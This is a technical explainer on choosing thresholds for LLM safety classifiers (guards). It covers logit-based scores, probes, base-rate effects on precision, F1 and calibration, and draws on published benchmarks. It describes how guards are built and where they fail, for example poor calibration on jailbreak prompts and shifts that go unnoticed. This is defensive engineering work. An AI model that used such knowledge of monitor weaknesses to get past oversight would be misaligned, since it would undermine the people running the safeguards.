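# Setting thresholds for safety classifiers when the base rate of harmful requests changes

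## Guard scores, thresholds and base rates

A safety classifier, or guard, is a program that scores an AI system's traffic for harm. Companies that offer large language models to the public run guards alongside them because a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests still answers some of them. If a request's score is at or above a threshold, the system may, for example, block the request or send it to a weaker model. Below the threshold, the request goes through as normal. A written policy, which varies by product, defines what counts as harmful.

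People usually choose a threshold that gives good results on a benchmark, a collection of prompts already labelled harmful or benign. Benchmarks often contain a large share of harmful prompts, most of them in English. Live traffic contains few harmful requests, and its subjects and languages differ. How well the threshold works on live traffic depends on a few rates, some of which change with the share of harmful requests and some of which need not.

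### Where a guard sits

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prompt classification, where the guard model receives only the user's text, from response classification, where it also receives the model's answer. A guard on requests can act before the model responds, while a guard on responses acts later but has more information, since a vague question about locks may draw a specific answer. The share of harmful items also differs, because when the model refuses a harmful request, the request is harmful but the response is not. A threshold that suits requests is therefore a poor guide for responses.

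A guard can also read the model's internal state. While a language model processes a request, it computes a long vector of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on those vectors. In the simplest probe that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, one takes the vector x for each of the n tokens, multiplies it by a learned weight vector w and averages the results. Adding a constant b and applying the logistic function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, gives the score:

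score = σ(b + (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ) / n)

A probe uses activations the model already computes, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Google runs misuse probes in versions of Gemini available to users.

Other guards are language models. Some are fine-tuned for the job, such as Meta's Llama Guard series and Google's ShieldGemma. Others are general-purpose models prompted to give a verdict. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of supervision systems, covers both kinds, including Llama Guard 4 and GPT-5.4.

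### Reading a score from token logits

A language model writes text, and a threshold needs a number. The number comes from the step just before the model writes its verdict.

At each position the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their sum (an operation called the softmax) turns them into probabilities for the next token. The prompt for a guard arranges matters so that one position carries the whole judgement. The template for the first Llama Guard, in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, lists the categories of unsafe content, then the conversation, then the instruction that the first line of the answer must read "safe" or "unsafe". If s and u are the logits of those two words at that position, the score is the softmax over the two alone:

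score = exp(u) / (exp(s) + exp(u)) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − u))

With s = 3 and u = 2, the score is about 0.27. The second form of the equation shows that the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. If the model always prints the more likely of the two words, it prints "unsafe" when u exceeds s, which is when the score exceeds 0.5. Someone who uses such a guard off the shelf and reads only the printed word is therefore using a threshold of 0.5, whether or not they chose it.

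Errors in a guard's score can come from the answer words or the denominator. Liu and colleagues list guards that answer "harmful / unharmful" or "yes / no" as well as "safe / unsafe", and with "yes / no" one has to check which answer means harm. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) distinguishes the two-word score, which divides by the combined probability of both answer words, from the probability of the same word over the full vocabulary. Suppose a model puts probability 0.2 on "unsafe", 0.3 on "safe" and 0.5 on other tokens. The full-vocabulary score is 0.2 and the two-word score is 0.4, so a threshold of 0.3 flags the request only if the two-word score is used.

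Microsoft Azure's model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, gives the probability of the first token as the "unsafe" score. In *Tutorial*, Hugging Face user LuisVasquezBSC points out that the first token Llama Guard 3 generates is white space, so anyone who follows the model card exactly gets the score from the wrong position. Adding the line breaks to the end of the prompt fixes this by making the label the next token.

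Some guards don't provide a score as readily. Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, contrast their own guard with Qwen3Guard, which writes its verdict inside a line of structured text and has a middle label, "controversial". A strict mode counts that label as unsafe and a loose mode counts it as safe. Wang and Li conclude that nobody can tune such a guard continuously. That seems too strong, because an operator with access to the logits could supply the fixed words that precede the label and read the logits there, much as with Llama Guard 3, though the resulting scores might not be good. But if a prompted model's interface returns only a verdict, the operator has no threshold to set and can change the guard's behaviour only by changing the prompt or the model.

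A guard score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily the probability that a request is harmful. The softmax makes the scores for the two classes add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that 70% of the requests scored 0.7 are harmful.

### From score to action

The basic decision rule, as Wang and Li write it, labels an item unsafe if its score is at least the threshold τ, and safe otherwise. They offer presets of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, named low, medium and high. The names refer to the threshold, so "low" flags the most items. Kramár and colleagues use "above τ" instead of "at least τ", which matters only when many requests have exactly the same score.

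Systems often have more than two actions. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a system with three, built around a guard for Bangla. The system refuses a request if the unsafe score is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the request to review if the guard's uncertainty (1 minus the probability of its most likely label) is at least 0.45, and allows it if not. A second profile lowers the refusal threshold to 0.35 for uses that call for higher recall. In the cascade Kramár and colleagues describe, a probe classifies a request as benign if its score is below a lower threshold and harmful if it is above an upper one, and a slower language model decides the cases in between. The response to a flagged request also varies. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some higher-risk requests fall back to a less capable model, and the system blocks others outright.

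### Four outcomes and five rates

A rule either flags a request or does not, and the request's correct label is either harmful or harmless, so each request falls into one of four cells. The numbers here are invented.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 76 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Suppose a guard screens 100 requests, 20 of them harmful, and flags 18 of the harmful requests and 4 of the benign ones. The base rate, written π, is the share of all requests that are harmful under the policy in force, 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the guard flags, 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests that it flags, 4 of 80, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 18 of 22, or about 82%. The flag rate is the share of all requests that the guard flags,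 22 of 100, or 22%, and is the only one of the five that an operator can measure without labels.

A guard's operating point is its recall and false-positive rate, which depend on the threshold and the population of requests as well as the guard. Raising the threshold can only remove requests from the flagged set, so both rates fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, but not always.

Recall uses only the harmful column of the table, and the false-positive rate uses only the benign column. Precision and the flag rate use both columns, so they depend on how many requests are in each.

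The table also depends on whether one counts single checks or whole tasks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) raises this issue for guards on AI agents, which can sound an alarm at many points during one task. The false-positive rate per check does not determine the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm. If a guard checks a harmless task 20 times with a false-positive rate of 1% per check, and the errors are independent, about 18% of such tasks will have at least one false alarm. In practice the errors within a task are unlikely to be independent, so one has to measure this share by counting tasks and cannot calculate it from the per-check rate.

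### Three ways a deployment can differ from a benchmark

Label shift is a change in the base rate and nothing else. Dengue diagnosis, the example in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020), is a good everyday case. During an outbreak more of the patients at a clinic have dengue, but a patient with dengue has the same sort of temperature and white blood cell count as before, and so does a patient without it. Because the features within each class keep their distribution, so do the scores that a classifier computes from them. Hence recall and the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold stay put. The flag rate moves, by an identity that González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, take from the law of total probability:

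flag rate = recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)

Precision also changes with the base rate. If the 20 harmful requests from the table were mixed with 980 benign ones, π would be 2%. The guard would still flag 18 of the 20, but it would also flag 49 benign requests (5% of 980), so precision would drop from 82% to 27%.

Domain shift is a change in what harmful or benign requests look like. González and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tracks opinions about a politician on Twitter. In 2017 Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet, and both positive and negative tweets got longer. A comparable shift for a guard might occur when a product opens to security engineers, whose ordinary work can look much like hacking. Recall and the false-positive rate can each rise or fall, and precision and the flag rate can change as a result. The base rate may or may not change at the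 same time.

A rise in the base rate of harmful requests is often a rise in just one type of harmful request. González and colleagues call this local covariate shift, a kind of domain shift that is easy to mistake for label shift. Suppose a guard flags 95% of requests for malware and 50% of requests for help with fraud. If the two types are equally common, recall over both is 72.5%. If fraud grows to 80% of the harmful requests, recall falls to 59%, even though the guard still flags each type at the same rate. Such changes are a large part of why pure label shift is an idealisation, and González and colleagues concede that its defining condition is hard to meet or verify in practice.

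The third change is in the policy, which changes the correct labels for the same requests. In an image example from *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a policy for medical education may allow nudity in a medical context, while a strict family-safe policy blocks the same picture. González and colleagues call a change in class boundaries concept shift. Such a change can move the base rate, recall, the false-positive rate and precision together. If the guard is unchanged, the flag rate stays the same because the same requests get the same scores, so an operator who watches only the flag rate will not notice the shift.

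Whether a policy change requires retraining the guard depends on how the guard works. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy but learns from examples that people labelled under it, so a new policy means training it again. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as an input along with the content, so a change to the text can immediately change its decisions and the flag rate. When Anthropic narrowed its biology rules in August 2026, it rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier together, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

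The next table applies one change at a time to the 100 requests above, with the threshold fixed. Under the assumed domain shift, the guard flags 14 of the 20 harmful requests and 12 of the 80 benign ones. Under the assumed policy change, the new policy allows 6 of the 18 harmful requests that the guard originally flagged.

| | Base rate | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
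| Starting point | 20% | 90% | 5% | 82% | 22% |
| Label shift | 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% | 6.7% |
| Domain shift | 20% | 70% | 15% | 54% | 26% |
| Policy change, same guard | 14% | 86% | 12% | 55% | 22% |

Real deployments mix label shift and domain shift. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) gives the example of a bank that trains a fraud detector on one type of credit card and uses it on another. Fraud may be rarer on the new card, which is label shift, and its holders may also spend differently, which is domain shift. If the bank adjusts only for the lower fraud rate, it doesn't correct for the domain shift.

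### The order of the task

Setting a threshold for a deployment involves seven steps, and most of them need the result of an earlier one.

1. Predict: run the guard on labelled examples and keep the scores as well as the verdicts.
2. Calibrate the scores, so that about 30% of the requests scored 0.3 are harmful. Expected calibration error is a common measure of the gap that remains.
3. Estimate the base rate in the traffic the guard will face. Some of the methods take calibrated scores as their input.
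4. Price the errors, both the harmful request that gets through and the legitimate one that the system blocks.
5. Choose the threshold in the light of the scores, the base rate and the prices.
6. Check recall and the false-positive rate separately for each subject domain and each language, because a good average can sit on top of a bad result for nurses or for speakers of Bangla.
7. Recalibrate when the deployment, the guard or the policy changes.

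## What a benchmark threshold does when harmful requests are rare

Under label shift, a guard has the same recall and false-positive rate on live traffic as on the benchmark. Its precision changes with the share of requests that are harmful, and falls sharply if they are much rarer in the traffic than in the benchmark. This happens even if nothing is wrong with the guard, because there are fewer true positives for each false positive.

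### Precision at different base rates

Out of N requests, a guard flags recall × π × N harmful ones and false-positive rate × (1 − π) × N benign ones. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives precision, and N cancels:

precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

Suppose a guard has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 4%.

| Base rate | Precision | Benign requests flagged per harmful request caught |
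|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 1% | 18.5% | 4.4 |
| 0.1% | 2.2% | 44 |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 444 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones. The guard catches 900 of them and misses 100. It also blocks 39,960 of the 999,000 benign requests. On a benchmark with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, the same guard would also catch 900 harmful prompts but block only 40 benign ones.

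People tend to overlook this effect, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through an example for software that detects break-ins on a computer network. A small hypothetical site logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusion has a precision of about 66% if its false-positive rate is 1 in 100,000, but about 2% if that rate is 1 in 1,000.

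Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits such a detector more than its ability to recognise attacks does. The same is true of the guard in the table. At a base rate of 0.1%, raising its recall from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 2.2% to 2.4%, while halving its false-positive rate would increase precision to 4.3%.

Axelsson worried that a security officer who gets mostly false alarms will learn to ignore all of them. The same worry applies to human reviewers who check the requests a guard flags, because they would have to read 40,860 requests to find 900 harmful ones. If the guard blocks flagged requests automatically, the false positives affect users instead, whose harmless requests are blocked.

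Only 100 of the 959,140 requests that the guard lets through are harmful, or about 1 in 9,600. This rate makes the guard look better than it is, because only 1 in 1,000 requests was harmful to begin with.

### The false-positive rate that a target precision requires

Solving the formula for the false-positive rate gives:

false-positive rate = recall × π × (1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − π))

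With 90% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, the guard would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% to reach 50% precision, which is about 44 times lower than its 4%. It would need a rate of 0.01% to reach 90% precision, and 0.8% to reach even 10%.

Raising the threshold to reach such a low false-positive rate usually lowers recall too, so the formula should use the recall at the new threshold. If recall drops to 60%, the false-positive rate has to be 0.06% for half the flagged requests to be harmful. Some guards may not reach that target at any threshold with useful recall.

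Confirming such a low rate also takes many benign prompts. If a guard flags none of n independently sampled benign prompts, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% therefore takes about 3,300 benign prompts with no false positives.

### Bounding the false-positive rate without labels

Rearranging the earlier formula for the flag rate shows how close it is to the false-positive rate:

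flag rate = false-positive rate + π × (recall − false-positive rate)

The last term is at most π. For the example guard at a base rate of 0.1%, the flag rate is 4.086% and the false-positive rate is 4%. An operator can therefore run the guard on live traffic without acting on its decisions, count the flags, and get a good estimate of the false-positive rate without labelling anything.

Because recall is between 0 and 1, the false-positive rate is between (flag rate − π) / (1 − π) and flag rate / (1 − π). If the operator knows only that the base rate π is at most 0.1%, a flag rate of 4.086% means the false-positive rate is between 3.99% and 4.09%. If a guard flags harmful requests more often than benign ones, its false-positive rate cannot exceed its flag rate.

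The flag rate also limits precision. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write precision in terms of the flag rate, which they call the firing rate:

precision = 1 − (1 − π) × false-positive rate / flag rate

A guard can't catch more harmful requests than there are, so its precision is at most the base rate π divided by the share of traffic it flags. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the guard flags 4% of traffic, its precision can't exceed 2.5%, however good its benchmark results were.

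To compute these bounds, the operator has to separately estimate a ceiling on the base rate. The bounds are also less informative when the flag rate is close to the base rate. If the guard flags 0.15% of traffic and up to 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, and narrowing that range requires labeling a sample of the flagged requests.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

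Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is one of several common measures of a guard's quality that do not reveal low precision. At a base rate of 0.1%, the example guard is 96% accurate, and a system that allows every request is 99.9% accurate. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) caution in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracy across samples with different base rates is generally not meaningful.

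A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Neither the curve nor its area changes under label shift, because recall and the false-positive rate stay the same at every threshold.

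The plot's scale is also a problem. If the guard's false-positive rate must be below 0.09%, only the first thousandth of the horizontal axis matters. Axelsson therefore cut the axis off at 5% for the weaker detectors and at 0.01% for the stronger ones.

The base rate directly affects a precision-recall curve because precision depends on the base rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compared precision-recall and ROC curves in a simulation. They drew scores for 1,000 positive items and either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones, with the same score distribution for each class in both cases. The ROC curves did not change. At one point on a mediocre classifier's curve, 500 true positives came with 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data, so precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

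Saito and Rehmsmeier also tested published tools for finding microRNA genes on two datasets. About 7% of the items in the first dataset were positive, compared with 0.8% in the second. For a tool called RNAmicro, AUROC rose from 0.858 on the first dataset to 0.886 on the second, while the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.559 to 0.054. The base rate does not account for the whole drop, because the negatives in the two datasets came from different sources. Still, someone who looked only at AUROC would have thought the tool did slightly better on the second dataset.

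McDermott and colleagues argue that, contrary to common belief, the rarity of positives alone doesn't make the area under the precision-recall curve a better measure than AUROC. They prove that correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring items improves AUROC by the same amount, but improves the precision-recall area more when the pair's scores are high. The choice of measure therefore depends on which mistakes matter. They also show that selecting models by the precision-recall area can favour groups with a higher base rate. In a simulation with two groups, whose base rates were 5% and 1%, selecting this way improved the ranking within the 5% group and, under the more realistic of two procedures, worsened it within the 1% group. A guard's developers could run into the same problem if harmful requests are more common in one language than in another.

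This dispute is about how to compare models. Choosing a threshold requires knowing the recall and precision at specific thresholds, whereas the area under a curve averages over many thresholds that nobody would use.

A precision-recall curve is valid only for the base rate of the data used to draw it. A classifier that scores at random has a precision equal to the base rate, so the curve's baseline is 0.5 on balanced data and 0.001 when 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. Under label shift, one can easily redraw the curve for a new base rate π by keeping the recall and false-positive rate at each threshold and recomputing precision. Flores and colleagues describe an equivalent method that weights the test items. If the test set has base rate π₀, each harmful item gets the weight π/π₀ and each benign item gets (1 − π)/(1 − π₀). For a balanced test set and a new base rate of 0.1%, the weights are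 0.002 for harmful items and 1.998 for benign ones.

### Thresholds chosen by F1

Developers often choose the threshold with the highest F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In terms of counts:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + wrongly flagged + missed)

F1 includes precision, so the threshold that maximizes it depends on the base rate. Suppose the example guard also has a higher threshold at which recall is 60% and the false-positive rate is 0.1%. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, the lower threshold is better, with an F1 of 0.93 compared with 0.75. If the number of benign requests rises to 999,000, the higher threshold is better, with an F1 of 0.46 compared with 0.04.

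Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derived the general rule by asking when flagging one more narrow band of scores would raise F1. The best rule flags a score s if

(π / (1 − π)) × (frequency of s among harmful items / frequency of s among benign items) ≥ J

where J is caught / (caught + wrongly flagged + missed) under that best rule. The base rate enters twice, through the odds π / (1 − π) and through J. In a rule based on costs, the right-hand side would be a constant set by the costs of the two kinds of error. J instead depends on how well the classifier does on the whole batch.

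If the scores are calibrated for the batch, the rule simplifies to flagging every item that scores at least half the best achievable F1. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% probability of being positive. In a large batch where every other item has a probability of 50%, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the item is not flagged. If the same item had the highest probability in its batch, the rule would flag it.

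They also prove that if a classifier gives every item the same score, it maximises expected F1 by flagging everything. A guard that cannot tell harmful requests from benign ones would therefore maximise F1 by blocking all traffic, even at a base rate of 0.1%.

When harmful requests become rarer, the best achievable F1 usually falls. The threshold that achieves it usually rises on the guard's original scores, because a given score now corresponds to a much lower probability of harm. If the scores are recalibrated for the new base rate, the best threshold usually falls instead.

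A guard can look very good on a benchmark of mostly harmful prompts. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) tested Jev as a filter in front of a small language model. Jev returns a probability for a judgement the developer specifies. On 970 prompts, its average precision, a summary of the precision-recall curve, was 0.997, and its best F1 was 0.971, at a threshold of 0.60.

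Of the 970 prompts, 720 were harmful, or 74%. At a threshold of 0.50, Jev blocked 698 of the harmful prompts and 24 of the 250 benign ones, for a recall of 96.9%, a false-positive rate of 9.6% and a precision of 96.7%. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same but only 0.1% of requests were harmful, precision would be 1.0%. Out of a million requests, Jev would catch 969 harmful ones, miss 31 and block about 95,900 benign ones.

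That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. All 250 benign prompts come from XSTest, whose safe prompts were written to resemble unsafe ones. One, for example, asks how to kill a Python process. Most real requests are easier to recognise as benign. But the false-positive rate would have to be about 100 times lower for half of the blocked requests to be harmful, and 250 prompts are far too few to show whether it is that low. Even if Jev had flagged none of them, its false-positive rate could have been as high as 1.2%, which would mean a precision of about 7.5%.

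Because 74% of the benchmark's prompts are harmful, a high false positive rate lowers F1 relatively little. With a best F1 of 0.971, the F1 rule flags any score that is at least a third as common among harmful prompts as among benign ones. Maximising F1 on this benchmark can therefore mean flagging scores that are more common among benign prompts.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari warn that the threshold with the best F1 for classifying prompts may not be the one that minimises harmful answers while keeping refusals of benign prompts acceptably low. When they scored the whole system, including the language model's own refusals, and averaged F1 over the harmful and benign classes, the best threshold was 0.74 instead of 0.60. Their warning is about measuring the wrong outcome, and the base rate is a separate reason not to reuse the threshold. They also found that, even within the benchmark, a threshold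 that kept benign refusals within 10% on part of the data led to 14% on the rest.

### The share of harmful items in guard benchmarks

The mix in the Jev study is not unusual. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) lists the share of unsafe items in 40 datasets for testing guards. Nineteen contain only unsafe items, so they can't be used to measure a false-positive rate, and any guard that flags something has 100% precision on them. The lowest share is 7%, in ToxicChat, which consists of real prompts from users of a public chatbot demo. The table adds counts from *Granite Guardian* (2024), which describes IBM's guard models, and from two studies that built balanced test sets, *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026).

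| Test set | Items | Harmful share | Benign items | Source of the counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 7% | about 4,700 | Bassani and Sanchez |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 31% | 1,158 | *Granite Guardian* |
| XSTest | 450 | 44% | 250 | Bassani and Sanchez |
| WildJailbreak sample | 500 | 50% | 250 | Rao and colleagues |
| Safety-Flag, each of seven parts | 198–200 | about 50% | about 100 | Hu |
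| BeaverTails | 11,088 | 55% | about 5,000 | Bassani and Sanchez |
| Aegis | 359 | 65% | 126 | *Granite Guardian* |
| Jev study | 970 | 74% | 250 | Cognetti and Krishnamachari |
| AdvBench (behaviours) | 520 | 100% | 0 | Bassani and Sanchez |
| HarmBench | 320 | 100% | 0 | Bassani and Sanchez |

Confirming a false-positive rate below 0.09% takes about 3,300 benign items. Only ToxicChat and BeaverTails have that many, and BeaverTails tests responses rather than requests.

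Hu points out that a test set with only harmful items rewards a model that flags everything. Balancing harmful and benign items avoids this and gives reasonably precise estimates of both recall and the false-positive rate from few items. But precision, F1 or a threshold taken from a balanced set may not hold at a different base rate. Even a dataset drawn from real traffic can lose that traffic's base rate. For example, the training data for WildGuard includes prompts from real conversations with chatbots, of which Rao and colleagues took exactly 944 harmful and 944 benign ones.

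F1 is still a headline figure for comparing guards. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ranks current guards by their average F1 on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, weighted equally. A guard with 90% recall and a 4% false-positive rate on every dataset would have an F1 of about 0.74 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest, only because the base rates differ. Artificial Analysis also publishes recall and the share of safe content allowed, which is 1 minus the false-positive rate. These figures are more useful than F1 because readers can put them into the precision formula with their own base rate.

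The base rate can also change which guard is best, or whether any guard is worth running. Hu compared models by a weighted total of their errors, with a miss counting 1, 5 or 10 times as much as a false alarm. At a base rate of 50% and equal weights, Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest total, flagging 19% of benign items and missing 9% of harmful ones. At 1%, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest total under all three weightings, flagging 10% of benign items and missing 54% of harmful ones. But by Hu's formula, flagging nothing would have given a lower total still at that base rate, even with a miss counting 10 times as much as a false alarm. Hu used each model's default verdict, so a higher threshold might have changed that result.

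Correcting for the base rate doesn't ensure that the benchmark's benign items resemble the deployment's. Axelsson suspected that a large US government test of intrusion detectors had varied the attacks between development and evaluation but kept the same kind of background traffic, which would make false-positive rates look lower than they would be in the field. XSTest's benign prompts resemble harmful ones, so they probably make false-positive rates look higher. When harmful requests are rare, the flag rate on live traffic is a better guide to the deployment's false-positive rate than either kind of test set, because it comes from the deployment's own requests.

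## Calibrating guard scores and correcting them for a new base rate

To weigh the risk of allowing a request with a score of 0.9 against the harm of blocking it, an operator needs to know how likely that request is to be harmful. Precision doesn't give this probability, because it describes the flagged requests as a group. Raw scores are a poor guide to it, and they can differ even between training runs of the same guard. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of prompt injection (instructions planted in a model's input to hijack it), reports results for one detector trained five times with different random seeds. The detector's F1 on ordinary test data varied by only about 0.002 either way, but the threshold with the best F1 on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

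Turning scores into probabilities for live traffic takes two steps. Calibration makes the scores match the share of harmful items in a labelled set. The base-rate correction then adjusts them for traffic in which harmful requests are rarer.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A guard is calibrated on a set of requests if, for every score p, a fraction p of the requests with that score are harmful. Because few requests have the same score, people check calibration by sorting requests into bins by score and comparing the mean score in each bin with the fraction of its requests that are harmful. A reliability diagram plots that fraction against the mean score. The points for a calibrated guard lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high.

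Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of requests in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (requests in bin / all requests) × |share harmful − mean score|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests.

| Score | Requests | Mean score | Share harmful | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
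| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.091, and about two thirds of it comes from the top bin. Requests in that bin have a mean score of 0.95, but only 80% of them are harmful, so the guard is overconfident.

Studies of guards usually calculate ECE by comparing the guard's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its verdict, with the share of verdicts that are correct. A score of 0.1 then counts as a benign verdict with 90% confidence.

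When nearly all traffic is benign, ECE can be tiny even if the scores that matter are badly wrong. Suppose a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones. A guard gives 998,000 requests a mean score of 0.001, and 800 of these are harmful. It gives the other 2,000 a mean score of 0.90, but only 200 (10%) are harmful. The gap in the top bin is 0.80, but that bin holds only 0.2% of the traffic, so the ECE is 0.0018. A guard that gave every request a score of 0.001 would have an ECE of zero, even though it couldn't tell harmful requests from benign ones. Flores and colleagues make the same point about a weather forecast that always gives the long-run average.

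Hu calculated ECE separately for harmful and benign items in the balanced Safety-Flag test set. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of benign items, had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items, 0.730 on benign items, and 0.368 overall. OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items, had an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items, 0.063 on benign items, and 0.127 overall. As harmful requests become rarer, the overall ECE approaches the benign ECE. Under label shift, OLMo would therefore look better calibrated on live traffic than on the test set, but it would still miss the same share of harmful requests.

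*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of language models used as judges, warns that ECE with fixed bins can be substantially biased and depends on the choice of bins. It mainly uses the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the score and the label (1 or 0), and log loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. When harmful requests are rare, both can be low even if the scores don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, giving every request a score of 0.001 yields a Brier score of about 0.001, so a guard's Brier score means little without that baseline for comparison.

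A more direct check is to look at calibration in the bins around the threshold. Flores and colleagues point out that a classifier calibrated only in those bins can still support the best decision.

### How well calibrated guards are

Liu and colleagues conducted the main early study, which tested nine guards on 12 benchmarks and measured expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins. Six guards classify both prompts and responses, and three classify only responses. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues regard any ECE above 10% as poor.

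The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation. Some of this variation is unavoidable, because a guard's scores can't be calibrated at two different base rates unless it separates harmful and harmless prompts perfectly. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so a guard would have to give every prompt a score of 1 to be calibrated on it.

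Most of the guards were overconfident. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had 90% to 100% confidence. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge were less extreme. Misses were generally more common than false alarms, which suggests the guards were too confident in their benign verdicts. On ToxicChat, for example, Llama Guard 3 missed 50% of the harmful prompts and flagged 5% of the benign ones.

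Calibration was worse on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. ECE on these prompts ranged from 34.9% for WildGuard to 69.3% for the first Llama Guard. WildGuard still had an F1 of 92.8% on them. This is possible because F1 depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, while ECE depends on the scores themselves.

On responses to jailbreaks, ECE also depended on which model wrote the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% for responses from Qwen and 37.3% for responses from Koala. Part of the variation is probably noise, because each of these groups had only about 60 responses, spread over up to 15 bins, and small samples inflate ECE.

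Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guards, including the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, on seven datasets. The table gives the ECE of eight of the guards.

| Guard | Average | Best dataset | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% | 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% | 23.8% |
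| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 11.8% | 2.5% | 29.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.9% | 2.5% | 21.1% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% | 26.9% |

Llama Guard 4 has a slightly higher average ECE than Llama Guard 3, but its log loss is more than three times as high (1.69 compared with 0.47), which suggests that it makes some very confident mistakes.

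Calibration figures from different studies don't agree well. Lek and colleagues report about half the ECE that Liu and colleagues do for Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI Moderation, ToxicChat and XSTest. Hu found WildGuard better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 (9.2% compared with 15.5%), while Lek and colleagues found the reverse. The datasets and set-ups differ, so operators have to measure a guard's calibration on their own data rather than rely on published figures.

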